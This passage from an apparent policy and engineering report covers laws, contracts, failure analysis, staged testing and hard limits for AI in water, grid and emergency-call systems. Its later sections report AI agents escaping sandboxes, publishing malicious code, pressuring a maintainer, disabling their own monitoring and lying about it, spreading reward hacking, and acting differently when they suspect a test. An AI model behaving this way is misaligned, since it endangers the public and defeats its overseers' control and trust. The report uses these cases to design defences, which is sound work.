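Article 26 also requires the owner to follow the supplier's instructions, assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it, and keep the system's logs for at least six months. If the owner has reason to think that using the system as instructed creates a serious risk, it must tell the supplier and the authorities and suspend use. A public emergency centre must also assess the effect on people's fundamental rights before first using such a system. The Act exempts safety components of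 utilities from that assessment.

Article 73 requires the supplier to report serious incidents to the authorities, generally within 15 days of learning of them. The limit falls to 10 days for a death and 2 days for a "serious and irreversible" disruption of critical infrastructure. The word "irreversible" could exclude many disruptions, such as a six-hour water outage that staff fully repair and that injures nobody. The two-day limit is also twice as long as the 24-hour limit for a warning under NIS2.

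Article 73 probably creates no practical duty for a water utility yet, because it concerns high-risk systems and the rules that define them are on hold. The postponement does not mention Article 73 itself, which belongs to another chapter of the Act.

### South Korea's law already applies

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It defines "high-impact" AI as AI that could significantly affect life, safety or basic rights in certain fields, including energy supply, drinking water production and the operation of transport systems. Businesses that provide such AI, or services based on it, must have a risk management plan, arrange for people to supervise the AI, prepare to explain its results as far as technically feasible, and keep records of their safety measures.

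South Korea's duties for AI in waterworks take effect almost two years before the EU's and are lighter. The maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,000, and the government promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing any fines. The duties apply to AI businesses, and it is less clear how far they apply to a utility that only uses a system it has bought.

### The United States: strong rules for some services

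The US has no general federal law on AI in critical infrastructure. The guidance from CISA and its partners is voluntary, as is the AI risk management framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency. The binding rules come from each sector and vary widely.

The strictest rules apply to the bulk power system, meaning large power plants and high-voltage lines. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes the standards, and federal regulators approve them and can enforce them with fines of more than $1 million per violation per day. Grid operators must staff their real-time control desks with people whom NERC has certified. Owners of the more important control systems must authorise and document software changes. Neither rule was designed for AI, but they stop a grid operator from replacing its control desk staff with an AI agent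 or letting a supplier update critical software unnoticed.

NERC's standards mostly exclude local distribution, which state commissions regulate. Water utilities serving more than 3,300 people must assess risks to their automated systems every five years and certify to the EPA that they have, but they have no software rules comparable to NERC's. Emergency call centres answer mainly to state and local authorities. As a result, an AI that helps run a regional transmission grid is subject to far more binding rules than one that sorts emergency medical calls.

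### Montana removed its shutdown duty

Montana is one of the few states with a law aimed at AI that controls infrastructure. As introduced, the Montana Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 212* (2025) required anyone using AI to control a critical facility to be able to disable that control and "revert to human control within a reasonable amount of time". It also required them to consider the disruption a full shutdown might cause before starting one, and to test a fallback and review it every year.

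The enacted text, the Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025), contains none of this. It only requires a "reasonable" risk management policy that considers NIST's framework or another recognised standard. MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* confirms that lawmakers removed the shutdown requirement by amendment. The owner has to write the policy after deploying the AI, and the act contains no deadline, test, filing requirement or penalty. A plan made under federal requirements counts as compliance, and the act does not require that plan to cover AI.

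The act also leaves out many systems. It applies only to AI that makes, or is a substantial factor in making, a "consequential decision", a term it does not define. It excludes tools that give information or recommendations in natural language if their terms of use prohibit unlawful content. An LLM that recommends chlorine doses to an operator might therefore fall outside the act. The act's list of standards also cites "ISO/IEC 4200", presumably a mistake for ISO/IEC 42001, and the Montana Code Annotated's *Infrastructure controlled by critical artificial intelligence system* (2025) repeats the error.

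The act's main purpose is to protect the private use of computing from government restrictions, which must be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored" to a compelling public interest. The introduced bill listed the ability to shut down an AI and return a facility to human control as an example of such an interest. The enacted version lists having a risk management policy instead. A Montana county could still argue that safety justifies imposing a shutdown duty on a private utility, but this would be harder to argue than under the introduced bill.

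Other states have considered both approaches. The Ohio General Assembly's *Ohio Right to Compute Act*, a bill that a House committee has approved, combines limits on regulation with a risk policy for AI-controlled infrastructure. New Hampshire's right-to-compute bill did not become law, according to Citizens Count's *HB 1124 (2026)* (2026).

California regulates how driverless cars respond to emergency crews, but two bills on human oversight of AI in infrastructure have stalled. SB 833 would have required oversight wherever state agencies use AI to run or control access to critical infrastructure (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 833*, 2025). It passed the Senate 37 to 0, but an Assembly committee held it on 13 August 2026 (CalMatters, *SB 833*, 2025). SB 1011 would have covered electric and gas utilities (DiFeliciantonio, *California lawmaker is trying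 again on AI in infrastructure*, 2026). Its sponsor, Senator Jerry McNerney, had it moved to the inactive file in May (LegiScan, *CA SB1011*, 2026).

### What New York is examining

The New York Public Service Commission's order of 17 September requires utilities to list every use of AI and disclose their policies, procedures and protocols for it. Utility Dive reports that the commission will compare these with commonly accepted frameworks for governing AI. So far the order mainly collects information, though it is sometimes called an audit. According to The News International's *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (2026), utilities must also state whether each system uses classical machine learning or generative AI, and must report twice a year.

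The order sensibly defines AI broadly enough to include software that only makes predictions or recommendations. The commission's concerns include made-up output, configuration errors, cyberattacks and "functional brittleness". It wants to investigate these risks and has not reported finding them at any particular utility.

The first inventories were due around 16 November, and no findings or recommendations seem to have been published yet. The inquiry would be more useful if the commission also asked each utility when it last ran the service without its AI and who can change the model. Even a utility with an excellent written policy may be unable to answer either question.

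### Who may approve, stop, restart and report

None of these laws fully divides the work among the people who build, run and regulate such a system. The AI Act comes closest, with separate duties for suppliers and for the organisations that use their products. The table shows a suggested division for the water utility, where the integrator is the engineering firm that connects the AI to the pumps and control screens.

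| | Approve | Stop | Restart | Report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | What the AI may do, and every change to it | At any time | Decides, through a named manager | Incidents to the regulator and supplier |
| AI supplier | Proposes changes | Advises a stop, but has no remote switch | Confirms in writing that it has fixed the fault | Faults to every customer, and to authorities where the law requires |
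| Integrator | Certifies that the limits and fallback work on site | During installation, with the operator's agreement | Tests the connections | Defects to the owner |
| Shift operator | Single actions that need approval | At any time, without asking | Only after minor stops that the owner has defined | Every stop and near miss to the owner |
| Regulator | Minimum requirements | By order, where the law gives it the power | May set conditions | Passes lessons to other utilities |

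The operator can stop the AI alone but usually cannot restart it alone. A needless stop does little harm if the fallback works, but a hasty restart may repeat the failure. The supplier has no remote switch because it cannot see whether the town is fighting a fire. Operators also need a written promise that nobody will punish them for stopping the AI in good faith.

Signing an approval screen should not make the shift operator responsible for the whole design. If the owner gave the operator too little time for a proper review, the owner should answer for the result.

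Who is liable to injured residents depends on national law. In the EU, a new product liability directive treats software, including AI, as a product, and covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. People injured by a defective AI system will be able to claim against its manufacturer without proving negligence, and the manufacturer can also be liable for defects that its later updates introduce. A utility can still be liable for its own mistakes.

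### When the supplier changes the model

Suppose the utility spends March testing a model that adjusts chlorine within a safe range. The model runs on the supplier's servers, and in June the supplier replaces it with one that is more accurate on average but reacts more strongly to a noisy sensor. The product name stays the same, and nobody at the utility knows that they are now using a model they haven't tested.

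EU law will close only part of this gap. The supplier will have to reassess a high-risk system after a substantial modification, but changes it planned for in its first assessment generally do not count as substantial. The owner cannot veto either kind of change. An owner, such as a utility, that puts a general-purpose LLM to a high-risk use can also legally become the provider itself, with all the duties of a supplier.

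The contract has to do the rest. The periods below are examples:

- The contract identifies the exact version of the model, its standing instructions, its settings and the tools it can use. The supplier changes none of them without the owner's written consent.
- The supplier gives 60 days' notice of a change and provides a copy for testing. If the owner refuses the change, the old version stays available for at least two years.
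- If a security hole needs an urgent fix, the fallback takes over until the owner has tested the new version.
- The owner can go back to the previous version within an hour.
- The supplier reports dangerous faults within 24 hours, including faults at other customers.
- The owner keeps its own readable record of what the AI read, recommended and did.
- The supplier obtains the same commitments from its own suppliers, above all from the company that makes the underlying model.

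A contract can't physically stop a supplier from updating the model. If the model runs on the utility's own computers, staff can block outside changes and check a digital fingerprint of the files before the AI takes control. If it runs on the supplier's servers, the utility mostly has to trust what the supplier says about any changes.

Freezing a version can leave known weaknesses in the software. Small utilities may lack the bargaining power to get these terms, although several could buy together. If a supplier will not agree to ask before changing the model, the AI should only advise.

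### Mandatory rules or voluntary guidance

The best argument for mandatory minimum requirements is that the people at risk cannot protect themselves, and voluntary guidance works best on owners who are already careful. McNerney supported mandatory requirements in the press release *Senate Approves McNerney's Bill to Ensure Human Oversight of AI*, which described keeping a human in the loop as a commonsense safeguard.

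The US power grid offers some evidence for this view. Its reliability standards were voluntary until the blackout of August 2003, which cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. Alarm software at an Ohio utility had failed without its operators realising, and investigators found that the utility had violated several of the voluntary standards. The investigators' first recommendation was to make the standards mandatory, and Congress did so in 2005. This history does not prove that mandatory standards have prevented another such blackout, since much else about the grid changed too.

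The best argument for voluntary guidance is that a bad rule can cause harm, and guidance is easier to correct than a law. A law that required human approval for every action, or an instant shutdown on demand, would be dangerous at some sites. In 2005, grid engineers had decades of shared practice to turn into law, but nobody has comparable experience with AI agents.

The EU's delay gives this argument some support, because lawmakers set duties years before the standards for meeting them existed. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the postponement only delays the problem. The State Policy Network's *Right to Compute Explained* praises Montana for combining a broad freedom with targeted safeguards for high-consequence uses. This seems too generous, because a policy that nobody has to test or file is a weak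 safeguard.

Much of the disagreement is about what the law should make mandatory. Rules about a particular technique, such as approval prompts, may be out of date within a year. A duty to be able to run the service without the AI, and to prove it in a yearly test, applies equally to a simple learned controller and to agents that don't exist yet. Montana's first draft contained nearly this duty in three short paragraphs, along with a warning to consider the effects of a shutdown. Prompt incident reports and owner consent to model changes would also make good legal minimums, and guidance could cover the methods.

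A town with two operators may struggle to staff even one test a year, so a state that requires the test should probably help pay for it.

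## Finding how the system can fail, and testing for it

A test catches only the failures that somebody thought to include, so the first step is to list the ways each action could do harm. Engineers have a well-established method for this, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson and John Thomas explain in the *STPA Handbook* (2018). With older methods, engineers mostly look for parts that might break. STPA also covers accidents in which every part works as designed but something sends a command that is wrong for the situation.

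The analysts first name the losses they want to prevent and the conditions that lead to them. They then diagram who controls what and what feedback each controller gets. For every command, they ask when it would be dangerous to give it, withhold it, give it too early or too late, continue it too long, or stop it too soon. Finally, they look for what could cause each of these dangerous cases.

### One pump command, step by step

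Suppose a learned controller decides when to run the pump that fills the utility's tank. It sends a command to the PLC, the PLC starts the motor, and a level sensor and a flow meter report the result.

| The command to run the pump is | Example | Harm | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Given wrongly | A crew has opened the pump for repair | Serious injury | The crew locks off the motor's power first |
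| Omitted | A large fire drains the tank and the pump stays off | Hydrants run dry | An alarm sounds if the tank is below 35% and the pump is off |
| Given too early | The outlet valve is still shut | Overheated pump | The PLC checks the valve before it starts the motor |
| Given too late | The pump starts at 20% instead of 40% | Too little water in reserve | Engineers set a lowest permitted start level |
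| Held too long | The pump runs on after the tank is full | Flooded street | A high-level alarm sounds at 93% |
| Cut short | The pump stops and restarts every few minutes | Burnt-out motor, pressure surges | The pump has a minimum running time |

The pump could fail to start for several reasons that a more accurate model would not fix. The level sensor may be stuck at 70%, so the controller calculates that there is plenty of water. The command may get lost on its way to the PLC. The PLC may receive the command while the motor has tripped, and the controller may record the pump as started because it never reads the flow meter. An operator may have switched the pump to manual but still expect the AI to start it.

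The analysis also gives deadlines for responding to a failure. Suppose the tank holds 1,000 cubic metres and is 40% full, and the utility never wants it below 15%. That leaves 250 cubic metres to spare. If the town uses 2 cubic metres a minute and firefighting uses another 3, staff have 250 ÷ 5 = 50 minutes to notice that the pump is off and start it. If an operator may need 30 minutes to drive to the station, the alarm must sound within 20 minutes. The alarm at 35% would not sound if the level sensor were stuck, so the utility needs a second alarm that uses the flow meter.

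The same questions apply to a 911 centre. Transferring a caller to a nurse line is dangerous if the caller is having a heart attack, or if the caller gets worse while waiting and has no quick way back to a dispatcher. The second case is an example of holding the transfer too long.

STPA doesn't estimate probabilities, and its results depend on who takes part. A night-shift operator and an electrician will probably think of causes that the AI's supplier would miss. STPA is also harder to apply to an LLM agent, which can combine its tools in ways that nobody listed. The analysts can at least treat each tool as a command and ask the same questions about it.

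### Seven ways an AI can go wrong

| Failure | How it happens | What staff may see | First response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad sensor data | A gauge sticks or slips, and the AI acts on a false reading | A reading that never moves, or two gauges that disagree | Control the pump by hand from a second gauge |
| Drift | The town, the weather or the equipment changes after training | Forecast errors that grow over weeks, mostly in one direction | Let the AI advise only, then retrain and retest it |
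| Invented facts | An LLM fills a gap with plausible text | A reading, part number or procedure that is in no record | Discard the output and find every action that relied on it |
| A target that defeats its purpose | The AI improves its score in a way nobody wanted | A better score while something unmeasured gets worse | Take the action away from the AI and correct the target |
| Hidden instructions | An attacker puts commands in an email, web page or work order that an agent reads | An action that nobody asked for, soon after the agent read outside text | Cut off the agent's access, keep its logs and call the security team |
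| Errors passed between agents | One agent's mistake becomes the next agent's input | Several agents agree, but all rely on one unchecked statement | Stop the whole chain and go back to the last measured fact |
| Copies that fail alike | Many sites or checks rely on the same model | Similar faults at several sites within hours | Move every affected site to its fallback and warn other users |

The usual fallback, the PLC's rule about 40 and 90, does not help when the level sensor is faulty, because the rule relies on that same sensor. Staff need to know beforehand which gauge to trust instead.

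Drift is easy to overlook because each day's error is small. If a new housing estate raises demand by a tenth, a model trained on older data will run the tank a little low every evening. A simple check is to compare the model's forecasts with a crude one, such as demand on the same day last week. If the model is no longer more accurate, there is no reason to keep using it.

Invented facts do more harm when agents share work. ASD's ACSC describes a fictional case in which overloaded agents start to make up results and agents further down the chain accept them as true. At the utility, one agent might invent a successful test of the backup pump, and a second might then book the main pump for repair.

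Shared models also weaken checks. If two independent reviewers each miss 5% of dangerous doses, about 0.25% of those doses will get past both. If the reviewers are copies of the same model, the figure could be close to 5%.

In December 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that attacks on AI agents through hidden instructions may never be fully solved, according to OECD's *OpenAI Admits Ongoing Security Risks from Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic AI* (2025). AI can also help attackers plan. Sabin (2026), in *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems*, reports that the security company Frenos asked ten AI models to plan attacks on industrial systems, and that three of them succeeded in roughly 90% of attempts. Frenos has a commercial interest in the result, did not name the models, and tested only planning. Even so, testers should assume that attackers understand the plant.

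### Agents that reach the goal the wrong way

The ACSC, part of the Australian intelligence agency ASD, gives the example of an agent that must maximise a system's uptime and disables security updates to avoid restarts. A real case followed in August, when an AI assistant in Australia booked gym classes for its user beyond the permitted period and removed another customer from a waiting list. ASD (2026) noted that the agent could not reverse this. An AI that a utility rewards for saving electricity could similarly let pressure drop on a street that has no gauge.

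More serious cases came from tests of hacking skill. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes exercises in which a model had to find a secret on a made-up company's network. The model was told that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had given it access. Claude Mythos 5 tried to get money for a phone number so that it could register an email account. When this failed, it found a free email provider and uploaded malicious code to PyPI, the public library of Python code. Fifteen real systems installed the code in about an hour. The model then used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's infrastructure.

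Early on, the model wrote that publishing the code would be wrong if the internet were real. It then argued that it must be in a simulation, partly because the computers' clocks showed the year 2026.

In July, Anthropic considered these cases closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, but it later changed its mind. Its fuller review of four incidents and seven runs found that the models had explained away evidence and taken reckless actions to finish the task. When researchers edited the record to make it clearer that the internet was real, Mythos 5 still went ahead, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

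Anthropic then built a simulated version of the exercise. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in 31% and 33%. These rates probably overstate how often this would happen in ordinary use, because an automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, also had an incident during a cybersecurity test in July. Mythos 5 went beyond the limits of the test in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. AISI (2026) found that no real-world harm resulted.

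None of these models was controlling a plant. They ran without their usual safeguards and under instructions to break into something. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use. The incidents have almost no bearing on a learned controller whose only output is a pump speed, because it cannot open an email account.

They matter much more for an LLM agent that has a login and a goal it cannot reach by permitted means. Anthropic had never run a test that mixed signs of reality with signs of simulation and had no permitted solution. AISI once gave a model a hacking test that was accidentally impossible, and the model ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's own systems. Outside hacking, in simulated software and data work, Mythos 5 tried to leave its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, in 59% of runs. Opus 5 did so in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none, so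 newer models seem to do this less.

A utility should test its agent on tasks it cannot complete. For example, testers could ask the agent to restore pressure in the north of town while the only pump that serves the area is locked off. They could also leave a colleague's password in the maintenance notes. The agent passes if it leaves the password alone and reports that it cannot do the job.

### What OpenAI has disclosed

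By mid-October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). In one, an agent broke into a data portal in June that belonged to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government didn't learn of it until September, Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident unacceptable.

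Two other cases are closer to control-room work. ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes agents that treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the safety monitoring over them. One then falsely denied having done so. OpenAI suggested that this might be harmless over-persistence but said it had no satisfying explanation. At a utility, an operator might ask an agent to clear nuisance alarms, and the agent might mute the alarm that monitors its own commands. Testers can make this request and check whether the agent mutes that alarm. The agent also should not have permission to mute it.

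These disclosures show that such failures happen, but not how often. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many runs the 19 cases came from. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found only its four incidents at that level of severity, but most of those runs probably gave the model no comparable opportunity. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 24 further cases from public documents, most of them probably from real use, so the problem also occurs outside test laboratories.

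Reporting is also patchy. According to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, OpenAI has said the AI field has no clear standard for reporting misalignment (behaviour that departs from what developers intended). Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, an AI watchdog, told Fortune (2026) that US transparency laws would not cover events like these. A utility can't assume it will hear about a fault in its model from the news, so it needs the reporting clause in its contract.

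### When one agent's cheating spreads

The best experimental study of how bad behaviour passes between agents is Vaid (2026), *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*. Vaid gave agents programming problems in which one of the automatic tests was faulty, so correct code failed it. An agent could report the fault or, against its instructions, cheat by writing code that produced the wrong answer the test expected. The study included 17 experiments with 20,111 agents.

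When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. The rate was 94% among agents who saw in a shared record that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, and 4% among those who saw only honest work. Rejecting a cheat only partly deterred other agents. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents (34%) who then saw one of these cheats in the record also cheated.

Warnings worked better. With one cheater in the team and no warning, 61 of 80 agents cheated. That fell to 12 after one honest agent had posted a warning that named the faulty test and the rule, and to 2 after two warnings. Handing the work to a new agent also seemed to help. Agents that had seen a cheat accepted went on to cheat on a new problem in the same conversation 70% of the time. When a new agent took over with only written notes, the rate was 39%, not much above the 32% for agents whose first problem had begun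 with an empty record.

The percentages can't be carried over to a waterworks because every task was a programming problem, Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, and most experiments used a single OpenAI model. The choice of model may matter more than anything else, since Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat.

The mechanism could easily carry over, though, wherever agents read one another's work and an automatic check decides what counts as done. If one agent fills in a missing pump inspection by copying last month's readings and the maintenance system accepts the form, other agents that read it may do the same. Sensible precautions include keeping rejected work out of the shared record, starting each job with a clean context, and testing agents together as well as alone. ASD's ACSC also recommends varying whether other agents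 are present during a test.

### Right once or right every time

An AI system in a control room needs to be right consistently, and most benchmarks don't measure this. Kelly and colleagues (2026), Google researchers, tried to measure it in *Humanity's First Exam*, using 544 questions that people find easy but that at least one AI model had already got wrong. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When a model had to be right across repeated tries and slightly changed versions of a question, the average fell to 86%. Mistakes in reading images made up 73% of the wrong answers.

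The researchers chose the questions because models had failed them, and the questions were not about pumps, so 86% is not a forecast for any plant. The gap between the two figures is more useful. Suppose a model reads a gauge from a camera image once an hour and is correct 97% of the time. If its errors are independent, the chance of a day without a misreading is 0.97²⁴, or about 48%. A test that shows each image once would score the model at about 97%, while its operators would see at least one misreading on about 52% of days.

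Testers should run each important case perhaps 20 times, with small changes such as a different time of day, different wording or glare on the gauge, and pass the case only if every run is acceptable. If a learned controller always gives the same output for the same input, repeating an identical test adds no information, but testing it with small changes is still useful.

### Five stages of testing

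The utility can now put the AI through a series of tests, each closer to real control than the last. The numbers are illustrative, and a utility should set its own before it sees any results.

| Stage | What the AI controls | What the stage can reveal | Example of a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay of past data | Nothing | Bad forecasts, forbidden commands | No command outside the permitted range in two years of data, including the ten worst days |
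| Simulation | Simulated pumps and tank | The results of the AI's own commands | The tank stays above 15% in 300 different emergencies |
| Hardware in the loop | A real PLC connected to simulated pumps | Late, lost or repeated commands | The PLC's own rule takes over within 10 seconds of any lost link |
| Running beside operators | Nothing, but it reads live data | Faulty sensors, situations nobody simulated | Three months, including the summer peak, with every serious disagreement explained |
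| Limited control | One pump, in a narrow range, with an operator watching | How the AI and the staff work together | Three months without an unexplained command, and a monthly switch to the fallback that works |

Replay is cheap and quick, but the recorded data contain only the results of what operators did. If the AI would have started the pump two hours earlier than the operators did, testers can't tell from the data what the tank level would have been. The test data must come from a period that the supplier did not use for training.

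Replay suits emergency calls particularly well. The count of flagged calls in Snohomish County doesn't measure how many emergencies the AI missed. A centre could measure this by playing the AI recorded calls whose outcomes are known. If the recordings include 50 emergencies and the AI misses two, the measured miss rate is 4%, but with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be as high as 14%. The centre would need several hundred recorded emergencies, in all the languages its callers use, to trust the result.

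Engineers can use a simulator to see what the AI's own choices would lead to. EPANET, from the US Environmental Protection Agency, is a free simulator for water networks. Before testing the AI, engineers should check that the simulator can reproduce a past incident they did not use to calibrate it. If the AI then handles 300 simulated emergencies without a failure, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 1%, but only for emergencies like the simulated ones.

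In hardware-in-the-loop testing, the real controller and network equipment run on a bench while a computer simulates the pumps. The bench should be well away from the live plant. Sabin notes that unexpected traffic can disturb industrial systems and that even a failed attack could interrupt a service, so a clumsy test might do the same. The bench also needs its own isolation. After its incident, AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests until it had tightened internet access, added live monitoring and reviewed its test design, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

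In the fourth stage, the AI receives live data and records what it would have done, while operators run the plant as usual. Operators should not see its suggestions at first, because they may start to follow them, which would make the comparison useless. Afterwards, an engineer reviews the cases where the AI and the operators disagreed. The AI will have been right in some of them, and these deserve as much attention as its mistakes.

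In the last stage, the utility gives the AI limited control and can widen it gradually. Three uneventful months are little evidence of how the AI would handle a rare disaster, so the criteria for simulated emergencies still apply after it has control.

### Testing the worst evening

Each stage of testing should include bad days as well as normal ones, and bad days tend to combine several problems. For the utility, a suitable test is a hot evening with the tank at 45%, one pump away for repair, a large fire and a level sensor that has just stuck on one reading. Testers should also send the operator as many alarms as such an evening would produce, because a test with one alarm and a rested operator would be too easy. The number of staff needed for such an evening is a separate calculation.

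Emergency centres can test a call-sorting AI by replaying the calls from their busiest storm at the rate they came in, with hundreds about the same fallen tree and a few about something else. An AI that sorts calls perfectly at ten an hour may slow down or mix up callers at 500 an hour.

Testers should test lost communications separately because the damage depends on when the link fails. If it fails before a command reaches a pump, nothing happens and the AI can resend the command. If it fails after the pump has carried out the command but before the confirmation returns, the AI may also resend the command. This is harmless if the command was "run at 70% speed", but resending "go 10% faster" speeds the pump up twice. Testers should cut the link at each of these points. They should also delay the data without cutting the link, because a tank level that is ten minutes old but looks current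 can be worse than no reading.

### When to take the AI out of service

The utility should also decide before the trial what will end it, because by then people will have invested in the project and will find reasons to carry on. Any of these should be enough to return control to the fallback while engineers investigate:

- The AI sends a command outside its permitted range, even if something else blocks it.
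- An agent uses access that nobody gave it, or changes its own monitoring or logs.
- The AI's record of what it did disagrees with the plant's own record.
- The supplier changes the model without consent.
- Staff cannot switch to the fallback within the agreed time.
- For a month, the AI does no better than the simple rule it replaced.

The first two should count even if they caused no harm. A blocked command is a warning, because the next wrong command might fall within the allowed range and go through. The last is a reason to end the project without waiting for an emergency.

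### Experiments in simulated grid control

*Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* (Marot et al., 2021) describes a competition that France's grid operator, RTE, helped to organise and that drew more than 300 participants. Their AI agents ran a simulated transmission grid in five-minute steps, and a blackout ended the run. The agents could reconnect lines, rearrange the connections inside substations and change how much some power plants produced. In one part of the competition an automated opponent disconnected lines, and in the other the share of renewable power varied.

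The organisers judged that, in one case, the best agent did better than a human operator could have. Even that agent caused blackouts in some scenarios. The agents were small models that learned by trial and error, and they are very old by AI standards, so their scores are a poor guide to what current systems can do.

The design of the tests has aged better. In a later competition, *Learning to Run a Power Network with Trust* (2022), agents also had to warn a human operator in advance when they had low confidence in their own actions. Each warning used up part of a limited budget that represented the operator's attention, so agents did badly if they called for help constantly or too late. A utility could use the same rule in its simulator, since an AI that hands over control at the right time is more useful to a control room than one that saves slightly more electricity.

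*Grid-Agent* (Zhang et al., 2025) used one LLM agent to plan changes to a grid that had exceeded its limits and another to try them out in a simulation before they took effect, with a way to undo them. A conventional power-flow calculation checked the plan, so the result did not depend on the language model's arithmetic. The tests used standard networks, which are much simpler than a real grid, with clean data and no tired operators. Success on these networks would justify moving on to hardware tests and running the system beside operators, but not skipping those steps.

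### When the model suspects a test

An LLM agent can often tell that it is in a test, which limits what any test can prove about it. In December, AISI published tests of several recent models. In one test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of runs whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it.

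A model can consider whether it is being tested without behaving differently, but Anthropic's analysis linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice by Mythos 5.2 in 43% of the audit transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic has published almost no estimate of whether this awareness made the model's behaviour better or worse.

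A model that thinks it is being tested may behave especially well because it is being watched, which makes it look safer than it is. It may also behave worse because it treats the harm as imaginary. In Anthropic's simulated hacking exercise, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions only after writing, correctly, that their surroundings were fake.

A supplier might use this to dismiss a bad result. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) advise against doing so in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. They found that Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for treating its targets as simulated, and often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that real people would be harmed. They saw similar results in models from other companies. If an agent opens the wrong valve in a simulator and says the valve is not real, the utility should still count it as a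 failure.

Monitoring the agent in service helps, but less than it used to. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) explains that developers typically have a second AI model review an agent's actions and written reasoning. Both sources of evidence have weaknesses. In the PyPI incident, Anthropic found that its monitor would have flagged only about 1% of the actions, because the agent's written reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. When the reasoning was removed, the monitor flagged about 50%.

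A monitor that sees only actions can also fail. In AISI's least protected simulated sandbox, 45% of Mythos 5.2's escape attempts succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with under 15% for earlier models. That figure excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused to try, and AISI tested a pre-release version without safeguards. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor agents are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

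Much of this does not apply to a small learned controller. A model that turns twelve readings into a pump speed cannot detect that it is being tested, although it may still behave differently on a simulator whose data are too clean. The five stages can provide fairly strong evidence for such a controller.

Running an LLM agent beside operators is the most realistic stage of testing because the data are real, but the agent may still notice that its commands have no effect. Testers can measure how such clues affect its behaviour by running the same task many times with obvious signs of a test and many times with as few as possible. If the agent uses the colleague's password in 2 of 200 runs with obvious signs and in 14 of 200 with few signs, ordinary tests are understating the risk. The utility should then plan for the higher rate, although the agent may have recognised some of the disguised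 tests too.

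## Limits that work even when the AI is wrong

Testing cannot prove that an AI will never send a dangerous command, so a utility also needs protection that blocks such a command whatever caused it. Safety engineers prefer to remove a danger by design, then to guard against it, and only then to warn people about it. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), an unchanged reprint of the international technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, gives the same order.

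For chlorine, designing the danger out starts with limiting the size of the dosing pump. If 2,000 litres of water pass the dosing point each minute and the pump can deliver at most 8 grams of chlorine a minute, the dose cannot exceed 4 milligrams per litre, whatever the AI commands. But when the flow falls to 500 litres a minute at night, the same pump could reach 16 milligrams per litre, so the utility also needs a guard.

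### Six kinds of limit

| Limit | How it works | At the water utility | What it cannot stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relief valve | A spring lets the valve open at a set pressure, without a computer or power | Protects the main from excess pressure | Low pressure, a wrong dose |
| Interlock | One condition blocks an action | The motor gets no power until the outlet valve is open | Dangers unrelated to that condition |
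| Safety instrumented system | A separate sensor, controller and switch have the sole job of bringing the process to a safe state | A second chlorine analyser shuts off the AI's dosing pump and starts a conventional doser | Faults in its own sensor |
| Limits on value and rate of change | The PLC rejects commands that are too high, too low or too sudden | Pump speed stays between 50% and 90% and changes by at most 5 points a minute | A bad choice within the range |
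| Narrow credentials | The AI's account can write only to named settings | The AI can set the pump speed but cannot edit the PLC's program | Misuse of the permitted settings |
| One-way data link | The hardware can carry data in only one direction | Readings leave the OT network and nothing comes back | Bad advice that people follow |

A limit is independent only if the AI cannot change it. If an agent's login lets it edit the program in a pump's programmable logic controller (PLC), the agent can remove the allowed speed range. A one-way link suits an AI that only advises, but an AI that controls the pump needs a path back into the network, which should carry only one number. CISA also recommends logging the AI under its own identity, distinct from any person or ordinary machine, so that staff can tell which commands came from it.

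### How much protection an interlock gives

Suppose the AI sends 12 dangerous commands a year and an interlock fails to block 1 in 1,000. The expected number of accidents is

12 × 0.001 = 0.012 a year,

or about one in 83 years. This assumes that the AI's errors have nothing to do with the interlock's failures.

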